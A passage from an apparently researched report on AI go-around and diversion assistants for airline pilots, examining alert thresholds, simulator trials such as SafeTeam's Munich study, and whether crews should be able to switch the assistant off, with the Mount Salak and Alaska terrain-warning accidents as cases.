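The consortium suggests two ways to resolve the conflict. One is to choose the model with the largest area under the curve. This would probably give a better model, but the area summarises performance at every possible threshold, so the airline would still have to choose a threshold. The other is to let users adjust the threshold. On 15 May, participants imagined a personal card that stored each pilot's appetite for risk. But the two pilots sharing a cockpit may have different settings, and the pilots most comfortable with risk would get the fewest alerts.

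A threshold based on the harm of each error, as in the go-around calculation, is easier to defend than one based on personal taste. The threshold would be lower for an alert that only prompts the pilot to glance at the speed than for one that prompts a go-around.

### Matching the alert to the risk

Several alert levels let one assistant use several thresholds. In SafeTeam's questionnaire, the five respondents chose a level for each of these situations:

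| Situation | Level chosen |
|---|---|
| Instability likely later (over 90% certain) | Caution (three), advisory (two) |
| Instability expected soon (over 90% certain) | Caution (all) |
| Instability detected (over 95% certain) | Warning (all) |
| Severe instability very likely or detected | Warning (all) |

An invented example shows how such levels could satisfy both sides. Of 1,000 approaches, 40 are unstable. The assistant gives a silent advisory on 100 approaches, of which 34 are unstable, and upgrades 25 of these advisories to spoken cautions, of which 21 are correct. The assistant therefore detects 85 percent of the unstable approaches, which should please the airline, and the pilots hear only four false cautions.

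Of the assistant's 100 alerts, 66 are still wrong, but 62 of those are silent advisories that require only a quick check. Pilots may learn to ignore these advisories, because only 13 of the 75 that never become cautions are correct. If they do, the assistant will still help with the 21 approaches that lead to a caution. The earlier experiments with multi-level alarms give some reason to expect a benefit.

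The questionnaire's levels would not achieve this, because every prediction requires at least 90 percent certainty. If the probabilities were well calibrated, at least nine out of ten alerts would be right, but a crew with a 60 percent risk of instability would get no alert. The researchers set these figures in their questions, so respondents could not ask for an earlier, less certain advisory.

Using a caution for instability that is likely later also fits poorly with the certification rules, because a caution calls for action soon. An advisory seems to fit better. Participants in the 28 April workshop proposed an advisory before the 1,000-foot gate and a caution after it. Those on 12 May preferred to separate three cases: the crew can still act, the crew must act, or it is too late to act. Pilots could see what to do more directly from these categories than from a level of certainty.

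The respondents wanted the assistant to display only one message at a time, with a warning replacing a caution and a caution replacing an advisory. Designers would also have to keep the alert level from flickering when the risk is near a threshold. For example, the assistant could raise a caution when the risk passes 60 percent and withdraw it only when the risk drops below 50 percent.

### A countdown or the remaining margin

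The assistant could show urgency as the time left before the approach becomes unstable, or as the margin left before a parameter reaches its limit. SafeTeam's respondents disagreed about spoken countdowns, and there are also technical reasons for caution.

A countdown depends on how fast the situation is changing. Suppose the aircraft is five knots below its upper speed limit and accelerating by a quarter of a knot per second. It will reach the limit in 20 seconds. If a gust doubles the acceleration, the countdown drops to ten seconds, and if the speed steadies, there is no countdown to display. The margin below the limit stays close to five knots throughout. It also shows the pilot which parameter to correct, but not how soon.

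SafeClouds.eu's continuous model predicts only whether the approach will become unstable in the next 30 to 60 seconds, so it could not support an exact callout such as "Unstable in 30 seconds." Martínez and colleagues suggest a simple flag in the cockpit for this model.

NASA tested a margin display with airline pilots. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness* (Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues) describes software that calculates an aircraft's safe limits during flight. Conventional displays take many of these limits from stored tables, which do not account for ice on the wings or a fault in the controls. The new software estimates how the aircraft is responding and adjusts the limits on the primary flight display to match.

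The limit on the bank angle shows how this works. In a turn, only the vertical part of the wings' lift holds the aircraft up. In nearly level flight, the steepest safe bank φ therefore satisfies

cos φ = *W* / *L*

where *W* is the aircraft's weight and *L* is the greatest lift the wings can produce at the current speed. As the aircraft slows, *L* falls towards *W* and the safe bank angle shrinks to zero. In one example without ice, the simulated aircraft could bank by 45 degrees at 161 knots but hardly at all at 142 knots. Ice reduces *L*, so the limit tightens sooner. On the display, red marks on the bank scale close in as the margin disappears.

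Ten two-pilot crews flew difficult approaches in a full-motion simulator, with conventional displays and with the new ones. In one scenario, ice had built up on the wings. With conventional displays, six of the ten crews unknowingly exceeded the safe limits, which included a buffer before the stall. With the new displays, the crews extended the flaps at higher speeds and kept significantly larger margins.

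In another scenario, a misplaced tail stabiliser pushed the nose up during a go-around. Six crews kept a larger margin with the new displays, three kept a smaller one, and one showed little difference. Only a few participants understood why the speed limit had become stricter, and one crew took it for a software error. The researchers had not explained the scenarios beforehand because they wanted to see whether the display was intuitive. Pilots who see a correct limit without an explanation may therefore suspect a fault in the system rather than in the aircraft.

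The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the margins, because the new displays also included graded alerts and a forecast of the flight path up to five minutes ahead, and Lombaerts and colleagues did not test these features separately. The alerts were an advisory 45 seconds before a predicted conflict with the limits, a caution at ten seconds and a warning when danger was imminent. The experiment also did not compare the margins with a countdown. In questionnaires, the crews rated the speed limits the most useful of the new limits, ahead of those for bank angle and vertical speed.

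For an unstable-approach assistant, a margin display would work best when one parameter is the problem, as in "Airspeed Low". The speed scale could show the limits for a stable approach, and the existing trend arrow would show whether the aircraft was about to cross them. A prediction based on a combination of factors has no single margin to display, so it would need a separate advisory.

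## What happened when pilots used such assistants in simulators?

In SafeTeam's 2025 simulator trial, the assistant's predictor missed seven of the eight unstable approaches, so the trial could not show whether its alerts make pilots more likely to go around. In an experiment on diversions, most pilots who received only finished recommendations did not notice a problem that the system had left out. Giving pilots information earlier in the flight might make such oversights less common, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

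### SafeTeam's trial in Munich

*Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) reports on five pilots from three airlines who flew with the assistant in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The paper does not give the pilots' flying experience. The simulator did not move, and its cockpit resembled an Airbus A320's, but it simulated a smaller jet, the Dornier 728. For each pilot, a researcher sat in the other seat and helped with the flaps and autopilot settings, so the trial did not test how two pilots would handle an alert together.

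The assistant made one prediction per approach, four nautical miles from the runway. If it predicted an unstable approach, it displayed "STABILIZE" in amber at the top of the primary flight display, among the autopilot modes.

After a practice run, each pilot flew six approaches to Munich, three with the assistant and three without, in random order. Each set of three contained one approach of each type:

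- In the standard approach, the aircraft was already lined up with the runway, but a tailwind built up as it descended.
- In the second type, the controller asked the pilot to hold 150 knots until four miles from the runway.
- In the third, the controller offered a shortcut that put the aircraft on final approach only about six miles out.

The researchers wanted approaches that would leave pilots unsure until the stabilisation gate at 1,000 feet. The shortcuts were realistic, as all the pilots said they meet similar situations at least occasionally.

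The flight data cover 24 approaches, the number four pilots would fly. The workload and situation awareness comparisons also use data from four pilots, and the usability scores come from three.

### Two predictions of instability in 24 approaches

Eight of the 24 approaches were unstable. In seven of these, the aircraft was too fast, usually along with another fault. In the eighth, it only strayed from the glide path. The predictor ran on all 24 approaches, including those where the pilot could not see its output.

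| | Approach was unstable | Approach was stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor expected instability** | 1 | 1 |
| **Predictor did not expect instability** | 7 | 15 |

Its recall was therefore 12.5 percent, compared with 53 percent in its original tests. The change of aircraft may be one reason, because the model was trained on A320 flights. Before the trial, the researchers had the simulator's autopilot retrace 88 unstable approaches from an airline whose data had not been used to build the model, and the model detected only 21. They then adjusted the airspeed fed to the model and lowered the alert threshold to a predicted risk of 5 percent.

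In the trial, the model calculated risks of 0.7 to 5.8 percent, although a third of the approaches were unstable. If the display had shown these figures, pilots would have seen a low risk on every approach. The scenarios were harder than ordinary flying, but a good predictor should have detected that from the speed and flight path. The trial shows how a model's probabilities can stop reflecting the actual risk on an unfamiliar aircraft.

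Pilots went around from only one of the eight unstable approaches, the one that the predictor flagged, and continued the seven that it missed. The pilot who went around said that he was already forming the decision, and that the assistant "helped to [ensure] and execute the go-around". Beller and colleagues say in their summary that the results support a safety benefit, especially for go-around compliance, but later acknowledge that they had too few cases to analyse compliance quantitatively. The later statement is sounder, because the predictor flagged only one unstable approach and an assistant cannot affect compliance on approaches where it gives no alert.

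After each approach, the pilots rated their workload and their situation awareness, meaning how well they had noticed, understood and anticipated what was happening.

| Average rating | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (1 to 11, higher is better) | 8.19 | 9.56 | Yes |
| Workload (0 to 20, higher is more) | 6.51 | 7.85 | No |

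The gain in situation awareness is surprising because the pilots hardly ever saw an alert. They flew twelve of the approaches with the assistant on, and the message can have appeared on at most two of them. On the rest, the pilots felt better informed even though the display showed them nothing.

The pilots may have taken the predictor's silence as a sign that the approach was good. If so, the higher ratings are concerning, because the predictor would also have stayed silent on most of the unstable approaches. The pilots may also have monitored the approach more closely because they knew the trial was about stability, or rated themselves more highly because they expected the assistant to help. We can't tell from the ratings which of these explanations apply, and with only four pilots, the difference may not appear in a larger trial.

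Beller and colleagues did not measure trust directly because the pilots had so little time with the assistant. Instead, they compared the model's output with the pilots' own ratings of how stable each approach had been, and found a weak correlation (0.26) that was not statistically significant. A stronger correlation would not have been better, because the model missed seven out of eight unstable approaches and pilots who agreed with it would have misjudged them too.

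The three usability scores were 65, 77.5 and 85 out of 100, and their average is in the range usually described as "good". They suggest that the message was easy to see and understand, but they don't measure whether it was correct.

### What the pilots wanted changed

In interviews after the flights, pilots said they liked the message's position and colour but had several complaints. All the published quotations come from two of the five pilots.

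The two pilots' main objection was that the alert came too late. It came at four miles, where an aircraft on a normal descent path is only about 300 feet above the gate and reaches it in roughly 25 seconds. One pilot regarded the alert as preparation for a go-around rather than a chance to save the approach. The other wanted it at six miles, which would leave about 1,000 feet of descent to adjust the approach.

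In the second type of approach, for example, pilots were instructed to hold 150 knots until four miles. The simulated aircraft's target approach speed with full flaps was 127 knots, and the trial's limit was ten knots above that, so pilots then had about 25 seconds to lose at least 13 knots. An alert at that moment would have given them no new information.

A late alert could also do harm. One pilot said it might make him think "I can still make it" and keep correcting when he should go around. The wording adds to this risk, because "STABILIZE" is an instruction to fix the approach.

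Both pilots also wanted the message to name the parameter at fault. One estimated that with a general message "you need three more seconds to realize which parameter is meant". He thought the worst case would probably be a false alert during a busy approach, because the pilot would search for a fault that did not exist and might meanwhile let another parameter drift out of limits.

One of them also doubted that a model trained on past flights could do better than a calculation of how quickly the aircraft can lose speed and height, given its weight, drag and the wind. He already had wind forecasts for the approach on his airline's tablet. The other pointed out that his airline's manual allows pilots to stabilise their speed later when air traffic control requires it, so an assistant that ignored this exception would give unwanted alerts.

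The following table compares the display with the preferences that SafeTeam had collected from other pilots in 2023.

| Requested in 2023 | Tested in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The parameter at fault, as in "Unstable - Airspeed Low" | "STABILIZE", with no parameter |
| No confidence figure or algorithm name in flight | Neither shown |
| Standard cockpit colours | Amber text |
| 30 to 60 seconds' notice | About 25 seconds before the gate |
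| Continuous prediction | One prediction at four miles |
| Short spoken alerts (requested by some, rejected by others) | Text only |
| A sign of whether the assistant is working | Not part of the display described |

SafeTeam thus omitted what the pilots had wanted left out, but it also omitted the item they had most wanted to see. Beller and colleagues write that earlier discussions had rejected a display of the assistant's reasoning, although the questionnaire respondents in 2023 had preferred a message that named the parameter. The pilots' requests after the flights support the questionnaire respondents' preference. Experience seems to have changed pilots' views on timing, since one group in 2023 thought 30 seconds sufficient but those in the simulator found a similar interval too short. The two groups may also have differed from the start.

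The trial did not test a confidence display, a display of the time left before instability, or an override, so it provides no evidence for or against them.

Naming the parameter may be difficult. For every approach, the software recorded the five inputs that most influenced the prediction. Beller and colleagues print an example for an approach classed as stable, in which the airport's air pressure had the most influence, the airspeed at four miles came second, and the date came fifth. A pilot can correct the airspeed but not the air pressure or the date. A useful message would therefore have to select from the factors that pilots can change, or compare the current values with the stability limits, instead of just listing the most influential inputs.

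The researchers propose an earlier alert and an optional display of the reasons for it, although the students in Tatasciore's experiments often left such a display off. They also suggest retraining the model to distinguish approaches that a pilot can still save from those that are already lost. They suspect that the present model mainly detects obvious cases, which pilots recognise without help. They accept that earlier predictions may be less precise, which would mean more false alerts.

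### Recommendations and continuous support in a diversion

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues that compared recommendations with continuous support, all but two of the 32 pilots were first officers. Their median experience was 2,500 flying hours. The pilots sat alone at a desktop simulator of an A320, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their weather, runways and distance. Each of four groups of eight used a different version:

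- The baseline version showed the table without any AI.
- The recommendation version appeared when an emergency began, ranked the airports and recommended up to three.
- The continuous version gave only hints, as yellow and red marks in the table, and adjusted them to the type of emergency.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Every pilot faced the same three situations in the same order. The first was an engine failure after departure from Geneva, and the system made a good recommendation, Paris Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland. Pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would avoid the nearest airport, Casablanca, and the researchers expected others to resist the system's recommendation to go there. In the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose it,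 including seven of the eight without AI. Even experienced pilots who only discuss a situation may not predict well what pilots would do in it.

The third situation tested whether pilots would rely on a poor recommendation. Hamburg airport closed because of a power failure, and the system recommended nearby Hanover. It did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there. In the real event on which the scenario was based, such diversions had filled Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers answered that Hanover was running out of space.

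| Version | Chose Hanover | Named traffic as a reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The increase in poor choices from the baseline to recommendations alone was statistically significant (p = 0.02). This p-value overstates the strength of the evidence because the test was only for increases and was not corrected for the three comparisons with the baseline. The result is still concerning because the participants were professional pilots who could see a complete list of alternatives as well as the flawed recommendation.

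The evidence that continuous support protects pilots is much weaker. The smaller increases in the other two groups were not significant, but this does not show that these groups did better than the one with recommendations alone. When the groups are compared directly, with six poor choices against three, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 16 percent of the time. Pilots with continuous support alone were also only slightly more likely to think of the traffic than those with recommendations (three pilots against two). A fourth pilot with continuous support alone also avoided Hanover, but for other reasons.

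A display without recommendations can still push pilots towards a particular choice, and the coloured marks may have misled some pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and elsewhere in red. Pilots without the marks called these runways unproblematic or did not mention them. Many pilots who saw the marks also considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover.

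Recommendations also saved less time than the researchers had expected. They timed each decision from when the pilot called up the system, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport.

| Situation | Difference in average decision time |
|---|---|
| Engine failure | Compared with baseline: recommendations 85 seconds faster (p = 0.07), continuous support 99 (p = 0.03), both 119 (p = 0.006) |
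| Heart attack | Both together 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone (p = 0.07) |
| Airport closure | No significant differences |

In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone had to check the suggested airport before accepting it. Six of the eight pilots with the combined version already had an airport in mind and used the recommendation to confirm it, compared with two of those with recommendations alone. The difference in time was just short of statistical significance, but what the pilots said aloud as they worked supports the explanation.

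After using the system, 30 of the 32 pilots said its greatest benefit was bringing the relevant information together. Seventeen were in favour of recommendations and 11 were against. Seventeen also asked what a figure included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach. Only three wondered why the system gave a certain recommendation, and only four how it weighted its criteria. Like the pilots in the earlier interviews, they mostly wanted to know whether the information fitted their purpose.

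### Why support before the decision might help

A pilot who already has a plan can compare it with the system's recommendation. Suppose each emergency has one best airport, the pilot without help and the system each choose it in 80 percent of cases, and their errors are independent.

| Out of 100 emergencies | Number |
|---|---|
| Pilot and system are both right | 64 |
| Only one of them is right | 32 |
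| Both are wrong | 4 |

When the pilot's plan and the system's recommendation agree, they are right in at least 64 out of 68 cases, or 94 percent. The pilot can accept these recommendations quickly and spend time on the ones that differ from the plan. For a pilot without a plan, every recommendation has the same 80 percent chance of being right, so the pilot has to judge each one by working backwards through the data.

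This benefit depends on the pilot and the system making independent errors. If the pilot's plan comes from the same data as the recommendation, both are likely to share the same gaps. In the extreme case, the pilot is wrong whenever the system is wrong, so their agreement adds no information. The Hanover case came close to this, because neither the marks nor the recommendations took account of traffic. Continuous support therefore works better when it frees pilots to think about what the system leaves out than when they base their plans on the marks.

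It also depends on the plan still being valid when the pilot needs it. Dealing with the engine failure took several minutes, during which the aircraft moved and the pilots' earlier understanding of their options became outdated. In the Hamburg case, most had prepared for an urgent landing but now needed an airport that suited the passengers and the airline. Zhang and colleagues found that after such interruptions, pilots tended to start again from the recommendation.

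Similar interruptions happen during an approach. A crew may have a good plan for slowing down until the controller offers a shortcut that removes several miles they had counted on. An assistant that continuously showed how much speed and height they still had to lose would have to update at once, because this is when an approach is most likely to become unstable and the crew have the least time to replan.

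### Other trials of go-around assistants

Duchevet and colleagues built HARVIS, an assistant that compares speed, glide path and configuration with tolerances based on expert pilots' knowledge. When the deviations become too large, it directly advises the pilot to go around. It also tracks the pilot's eyes and can direct attention to an abnormal parameter that the pilot has neglected. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review that Duchevet co-wrote, describes a 2022 trial of the system.

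Seven professional pilots flew approaches in an A320 simulator with and without HARVIS. According to Causse and colleagues, HARVIS significantly improved the accuracy and timeliness of go-around decisions. The pilots reported high trust, particularly when the system explained its reasoning, but their workload did not fall significantly. This experiment is the most direct evidence that an assistant can improve the decision SafeTeam hoped to influence. The review mentions a risk of complacency but does not give the size of the improvement, how often HARVIS was wrong or how pilots responded when it was. HARVIS also had an easier task than SafeTeam's predictor, because it responded to deviations that had already occurred.

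The same review describes a system called the Cognitive Shadow, which learns how an individual pilot usually decides and warns the pilot when a decision departs from that pattern. Three experienced pilots decided whether to continue or go around in simulated unstable approaches. Models of the individual pilots predicted their decisions with about 89 percent accuracy, and a model of the whole group did so with 100 percent accuracy. These figures measure how well the models matched the pilots, not whether the decisions were right. Crews in real operations continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches. A model trained on their decisions would learn to predict continuing, and might warn a pilot who correctly decided to go around.

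A third system, the Flight Eye Tracking Assistant, gives a spoken reminder such as "check speed" when a pilot has not looked at an instrument for too long. Five professional pilots looked at the relevant instruments more often when they used it. Their workload and speed deviations rose slightly in easy scenarios, but they tended to hold their heading more accurately in harder ones. The developers also noted that the voice could interfere with radio calls. In later work, Schwerd and Schulte greatly reduced unnecessary reminders by also checking whether the flight parameters were concerning. These results suggest that even a reminder about the right instrument can distract a pilot who does not need it.

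The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran two larger studies in 2025. One examined how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust an assistant, which is close to the question of what to display. In that study, 21 commercial pilots flew three scenarios with and without an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing for tasks such as following air traffic control instructions (DLR, 2025). DLR's November 2025 announcement gives no results.

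In the other study, which DLR (2025) announced in July, 19 commercial pilots used a display that divides tasks between the pilot and the automation. One version offered several solutions to a problem, and the other offered a single recommendation to accept or reject. DLR reports only that the display can be helpful and doesn't say which version worked better.

### A few hours compared with months of use

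Measuring an effect on go-arounds would take a much larger trial than any of these. If pilots went around from 10 percent of unstable approaches without an assistant and 30 percent with one, researchers would need about 62 unstable approaches in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this large difference. If one approach in three were unstable, as in SafeTeam, and each pilot flew six approaches, the trial would need about 62 pilots, and more in practice because approaches by the same pilot tend to be alike. The assistant could produce such an effect only if the predictor detected most of the unstable approaches.

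Trials also need enough wrong outputs, in a realistic order. SafeTeam's trial had only one false prediction of instability, which provides little evidence of how pilots respond to false alerts in general. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included a poor recommendation, but each pilot saw it only once, after two recommendations that nearly all of them had accepted. This order is reasonable, since most advice from a real system would be good, but the experiment does not show whether the pilots would have relied on the system less afterward.

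The pilots also had little time to learn to use the assistants. Those in Munich flew three approaches with the assistant, and those in the diversion experiment made three decisions in a session of about 90 minutes. In one of Tatasciore's experiments, a fuller display made no difference during the first 50 missions but helped in the last 50. A trial of three approaches is too short to show a benefit that develops this slowly, or habits that form slowly, such as checking the speed less often.

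In airline service, pilots would see alerts at a very different rate. Suppose a pilot flies 30 approaches a month with the SafeClouds.eu model that predicts once, at four miles, and the model performs as well as in its original tests. If 4 percent of approaches are unstable, the pilot would see about nine alerts a year, one or two of them false, and the model would miss about seven unstable approaches. Alerts would usually be more than a month apart, so a false one early on could shape a pilot's opinion for a long time. Months without an alert could also lead a crew to believe that the assistant was monitoring their speed for them. To detect either effect, researchers would have to follow crews for a year or more and record how they monitor approaches without alerts.

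## Should pilots be able to switch the whole assistant off?

SafeTeam's questionnaire respondents wanted a general override, a control that disables the whole assistant, to deal with false alerts, system errors and unusual situations. Pilots can already ignore the assistant, so a general override would give them no extra authority over the aircraft. It would only remove information and the sounds and colours that draw attention to it. That helps when the assistant has failed or is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, but crews can mistake a correct, surprising alert for a failure. Investigators have found terrain warnings switched off in several crashes, although in Alaska pilots had good reason to switch them off because the alert limits were unsuitable.

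### What SafeTeam's respondents asked for

In the questionnaire, the SafeTeam Consortium asked whether "an overall 'override' feature should be available" and invited those who said yes to suggest a design. It lists an "inhibit/override capability" among the features respondents wanted, and mentions the existing inhibit buttons for the ground proximity warning system as one way to provide it. It does not report how many of the five respondents said yes, or why.

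The question also left "override" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of a mute button or a way to suppress one type of alert. The consortium's final list treats these separately:

| Requirement | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Mute the alerts | Less distraction, and less masking of other alerts |
| Override or disable the system | "Prevent false positives", and handle system errors and other special situations |
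| Put the assistant on standby, completely or partially | No distraction from nuisance alerts |

The standby requirement comes from the project's internal workshop in May 2023, where participants compared it to the inhibit button for Airbus's runway overrun warning. Pegasus and the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) both attended, and all five questionnaire respondents worked for Pegasus, the CAA or its advisory arm, so the workshop and questionnaire requests are hardly independent. No one at the other workshops asked for an override, but the interviewers' prepared questions did not mention one.

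An override hides all of the predictor's alerts from the crew, both false and correct. It does not make the predictor more accurate, so the phrase "prevent false positives" is misleading.

### What the crew would lose

How much a crew lose by switching the assistant off depends on the quality of its alerts. Over 1,000 approaches, a pilot who switches off the SafeClouds.eu model that predicts once, at four miles, avoids about five false alerts and loses about 21 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a false alert does over four times as much harm as a correct alert does good. Switching off the early Newark model at three miles avoids about 102 false alerts and loses about 30 correct ones, which makes sense even if a false alert does only a third as much harm as a correct one does good. A general override is therefore most useful when the assistant gives so many false alerts that airlines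 should not have installed it.

A pilot could do better by switching the assistant off only when its alerts are likely to be wrong. This takes the same ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones as judging a single alert, but the pilot has to use it before seeing the alerts.

### The case for a general override

Near the ground, a false alert takes attention that the crew need for flying. One pilot in SafeTeam's simulator trial worried about this, and the eye-tracking assistant's voice could also interfere with radio calls. Switching the assistant off helps only if the alerts would otherwise continue, because it can't undo the first distraction and reaching for the switch adds another.

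Designers can choose how long warnings continue. One suggestion in SafeTeam's questionnaire was to repeat a spoken warning every five seconds until the condition ended. An aircraft takes about 85 seconds to descend the last 1,000 feet, so a false warning that began at the stabilisation gate could repeat about 17 times before landing. Another suggestion was to stop after two repetitions, which would leave pilots with far fewer warnings to switch off.

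A faulty assistant could also mask more important alerts. When Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, stalled over the Atlantic, the crew's only stall alert was a spoken warning, which another alert masked at first, according to van Baelen (2020), in *Haptic Feedback for Flight Envelope Protection*. That case involved sound and no faulty assistant. A mute button, or a fixed order of priority between alerts, would deal with such masking while leaving the information on the display. The SafeTeam Consortium likewise give masking as a reason for muting, not for an override. The crew need to switch off the whole assistant only if a fault also corrupts the display or defeats the order of priority.

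The assistant may also be unreliable at some airports, in some winds or on some aircraft. There is good evidence for this, since SafeTeam's predictor missed most unstable approaches on an unfamiliar aircraft type. But a pilot would have had no reason to switch it off, because these errors produced no alert. Where the errors are false alerts, as they might be in the winds at Funchal, the airline usually knows the airport in advance, so it can decide on the ground, with data from many flights, whether the assistant should run there.

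The consortium's plans leave open who would decide to switch the assistant off. The prediction mode is meant to be inactive whenever an approach is outside the conditions the model was designed for, but the plans' table of modes has the inactive mode start "upon Pilot input". The pilot will need some way to turn the assistant off unless it can detect unfamiliar conditions by itself, in which case this reason for an override mostly disappears.

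Another argument for an off switch is that the captain is responsible for the flight and should therefore decide which equipment to use. This is a judgement about authority that experiments can't settle. One objection is that a captain can be responsible for a decision without having the right to hide relevant information from the other pilot. Participants in SafeTeam's workshops hoped that an automated callout would help when a copilot hesitated to correct the captain. If the captain can silence the assistant, the copilots who most need that support could lose it.

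Pilots may be more willing to use a system they can control. Miller, Holley and Halawi (2023), in *The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck*, argue that pilots will trust an AI system only if they understand it and have the authority to override it. Nearly all the pilots in the later survey of 220 wanted to stay informed and be able to override AI decisions, but they were not asked about switching off a whole system. None of the simulator trials of go-around assistants compared pilots who had an off switch with pilots who did not.

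### The case against it

Switching the assistant off could become a habit, because the pilot immediately gets a quieter cockpit and rarely sees any harm from it. A pilot who switched off the SafeClouds.eu model would usually miss less than one correct alert a month. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so the pilot might not notice having missed an alert. An airline could counter this by showing pilots afterwards which alerts the assistant would have given, if it kept calculating while switched off.

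Crews may also forget that the assistant is off, because alerts are so rare that they would seldom notice the difference. The questionnaire respondents wanted the central screen to show an override, which would help if the crew looked there. Forgetting matters more if pilots have come to depend on the assistant.

van Baelen found signs of such dependence in an experiment on flight controls that push back. A side stick that moved to show the required input improved private pilots' safety margins from its first use, but the margins worsened when he removed this guidance. In a separate experiment, pilots who had learned with a stick that only vibrated did not get worse without the vibrations. The effect of switching an assistant off may therefore depend on whether it has taught pilots to recognise a problem or has shown them what to do each time.

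A more serious concern is that crews determined to land may be the most likely to switch the assistant off. Participants in SafeTeam's 12 May workshop said that accidents after unstable approaches often result from fixation on landing, and that a prediction tool would be useful in those situations. Suppose 4 percent of approaches were unstable, and crews switched the assistant off on 20 percent of those and 5 percent of stable ones. They would switch it off on fewer than 6 percent of all approaches, but would lose its help on a fifth of the unstable ones.

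A defender of the override could reply that fixated crews would have ignored the alert anyway, since crews already continue nearly all unstable approaches. The switch does harm only when the alert would have changed the crew's mind, and nobody knows how often that is. The claim that fixated crews would use the switch is also a guess, though a reasonable one.

An off switch can also hide poor alert design, because pilots who can silence a bad system have less reason to complain about it. But pilots without a switch would learn to ignore the alerts, which hides the problem even more. If the airline recorded each time a pilot switched the system off, a cluster at one airport could reveal a badly chosen limit.

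### Mount Salak: a correct warning that looked like a fault

Terrain warnings are the best test of these arguments, because pilots have been able to switch them off for years. A modern terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) is also a predictor that projects the aircraft's path up to two minutes ahead and compares it with a stored map of the ground.

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta hit a ridge of Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (NTSC) gives enough detail to reconstruct the flight's last 38 seconds.

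| Seconds after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | TAWS: "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2 to 8 | TAWS: "Avoid terrain", six times |
| 3 | Copilot: "What is that?" |
| 10 | The captain has switched the terrain warning off |
| 11 | Captain: "may be ... data base" |
| 24 | Last moment at which a recovery could have succeeded |
| 31 | A separate system warns that the landing gear is not down |
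| 38 | Impact |

The investigators concluded that the captain thought an error in the terrain database had caused the warning. His reason, a system error, is on SafeTeam's list of reasons for an override. He knew the warning system well, having supervised its certification tests and taken part in nine of the test flights.

The captain lacked a correct picture of the ground. The crew's charts did not show the terrain, there was cloud in the area, and the pilots did not know they were near mountains. Two minutes before the warning, the captain had shown a guest the terrain display while the aircraft was pointing towards flat land, and the guest had remarked that it was flat. The NTSC thought this remark could have led the captain to believe that the whole area was flat. A warning about a mountain then seemed absurd to him when he most needed it.

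The switch silenced the voice warning and, as the simulator test showed, also removed the red marks for dangerous terrain from both pilots' navigation displays. At that point, the crew still had 14 seconds to save the aircraft. We can't know whether they would have done so if the warning had continued, since the captain had not reacted in the first ten seconds. But the switch removed evidence that might have changed his mind, and the gear warning came seven seconds too late.

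He also had no way of knowing that another safeguard was missing. Jakarta's radar could have alerted the controller to an aircraft flying too low, but nobody had entered the terrain around Mount Salak and the function was not in operation.

The earlier rule for go-arounds also applies when a pilot doubts a warning. If hitting a mountain is at least 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, the crew should climb even when they are 99.9 percent sure that the warning is false. They can investigate the database afterwards. The warning system's manual called for immediate action on a red warning, but also allowed pilots to inhibit the forward-looking function if they had "concerns about the reliability or appropriateness" of its alerts. In the passages the NTSC quotes, the manufacturer did not explain that pilots should climb first.

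For an unstable-approach assistant, the stakes in a single case are usually lower, but a fault is just as hard to recognise. If the assistant correctly predicts instability, a crew who believe their speed and descent are under control will find it hard to accept, and may conclude in good faith that the assistant is broken.

### Alaska: limits that did not fit the flying

The Alaskan accidents happened for a different reason. On 25 June 2015, a Promech Air floatplane on a sightseeing flight hit a mountainside near Ketchikan, killing the pilot and eight passengers, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* reports that the pilot had switched off the terrain warning, and that this is common practice in mountainous country because the alerts are so frequent. Aviation Week's *The Need For Terrain Warning Systems* reports that pilots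 at Promech and similar operators complained of continuous warnings below 700 feet above the ground. They often flew at 500 feet or lower, so they kept the warnings off most of the time.

On 2 October 2016, a Cessna 208B of Hageland Aviation crashed near Togiak. In *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, the NTSB's Frantz (2018) describes a conflict between the terrain warning, which gave alerts when the ground ahead came within 700 feet of the aircraft's altitude, and the rules for visual flight by day, which allowed such aircraft to fly as low as 500 feet above the ground. A simulation showed the crew would have received alerts almost continuously.

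Hageland's pilots routinely inhibited the alerts when they flew low. The crew of a second flight did so on the day of the accident, and the accident crew probably did too. According to Infotel, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots "had to inhibit it" to fly at that height.

These accidents support both sides' premises about false and nuisance alerts. Continuous alerts distract pilots so badly that switching them off is reasonable, and switching them off becomes routine. It is less clear that the switch caused the crashes. Suppose pilots inhibit the warning on 80 percent of low flights. Even if the warning never prevented a crash, about 80 percent of crashes would occur with it off. If it prevented half of the crashes on flights where it was on, the share would be about 89 percent. A few accidents aren't enough to tell which of these is true.

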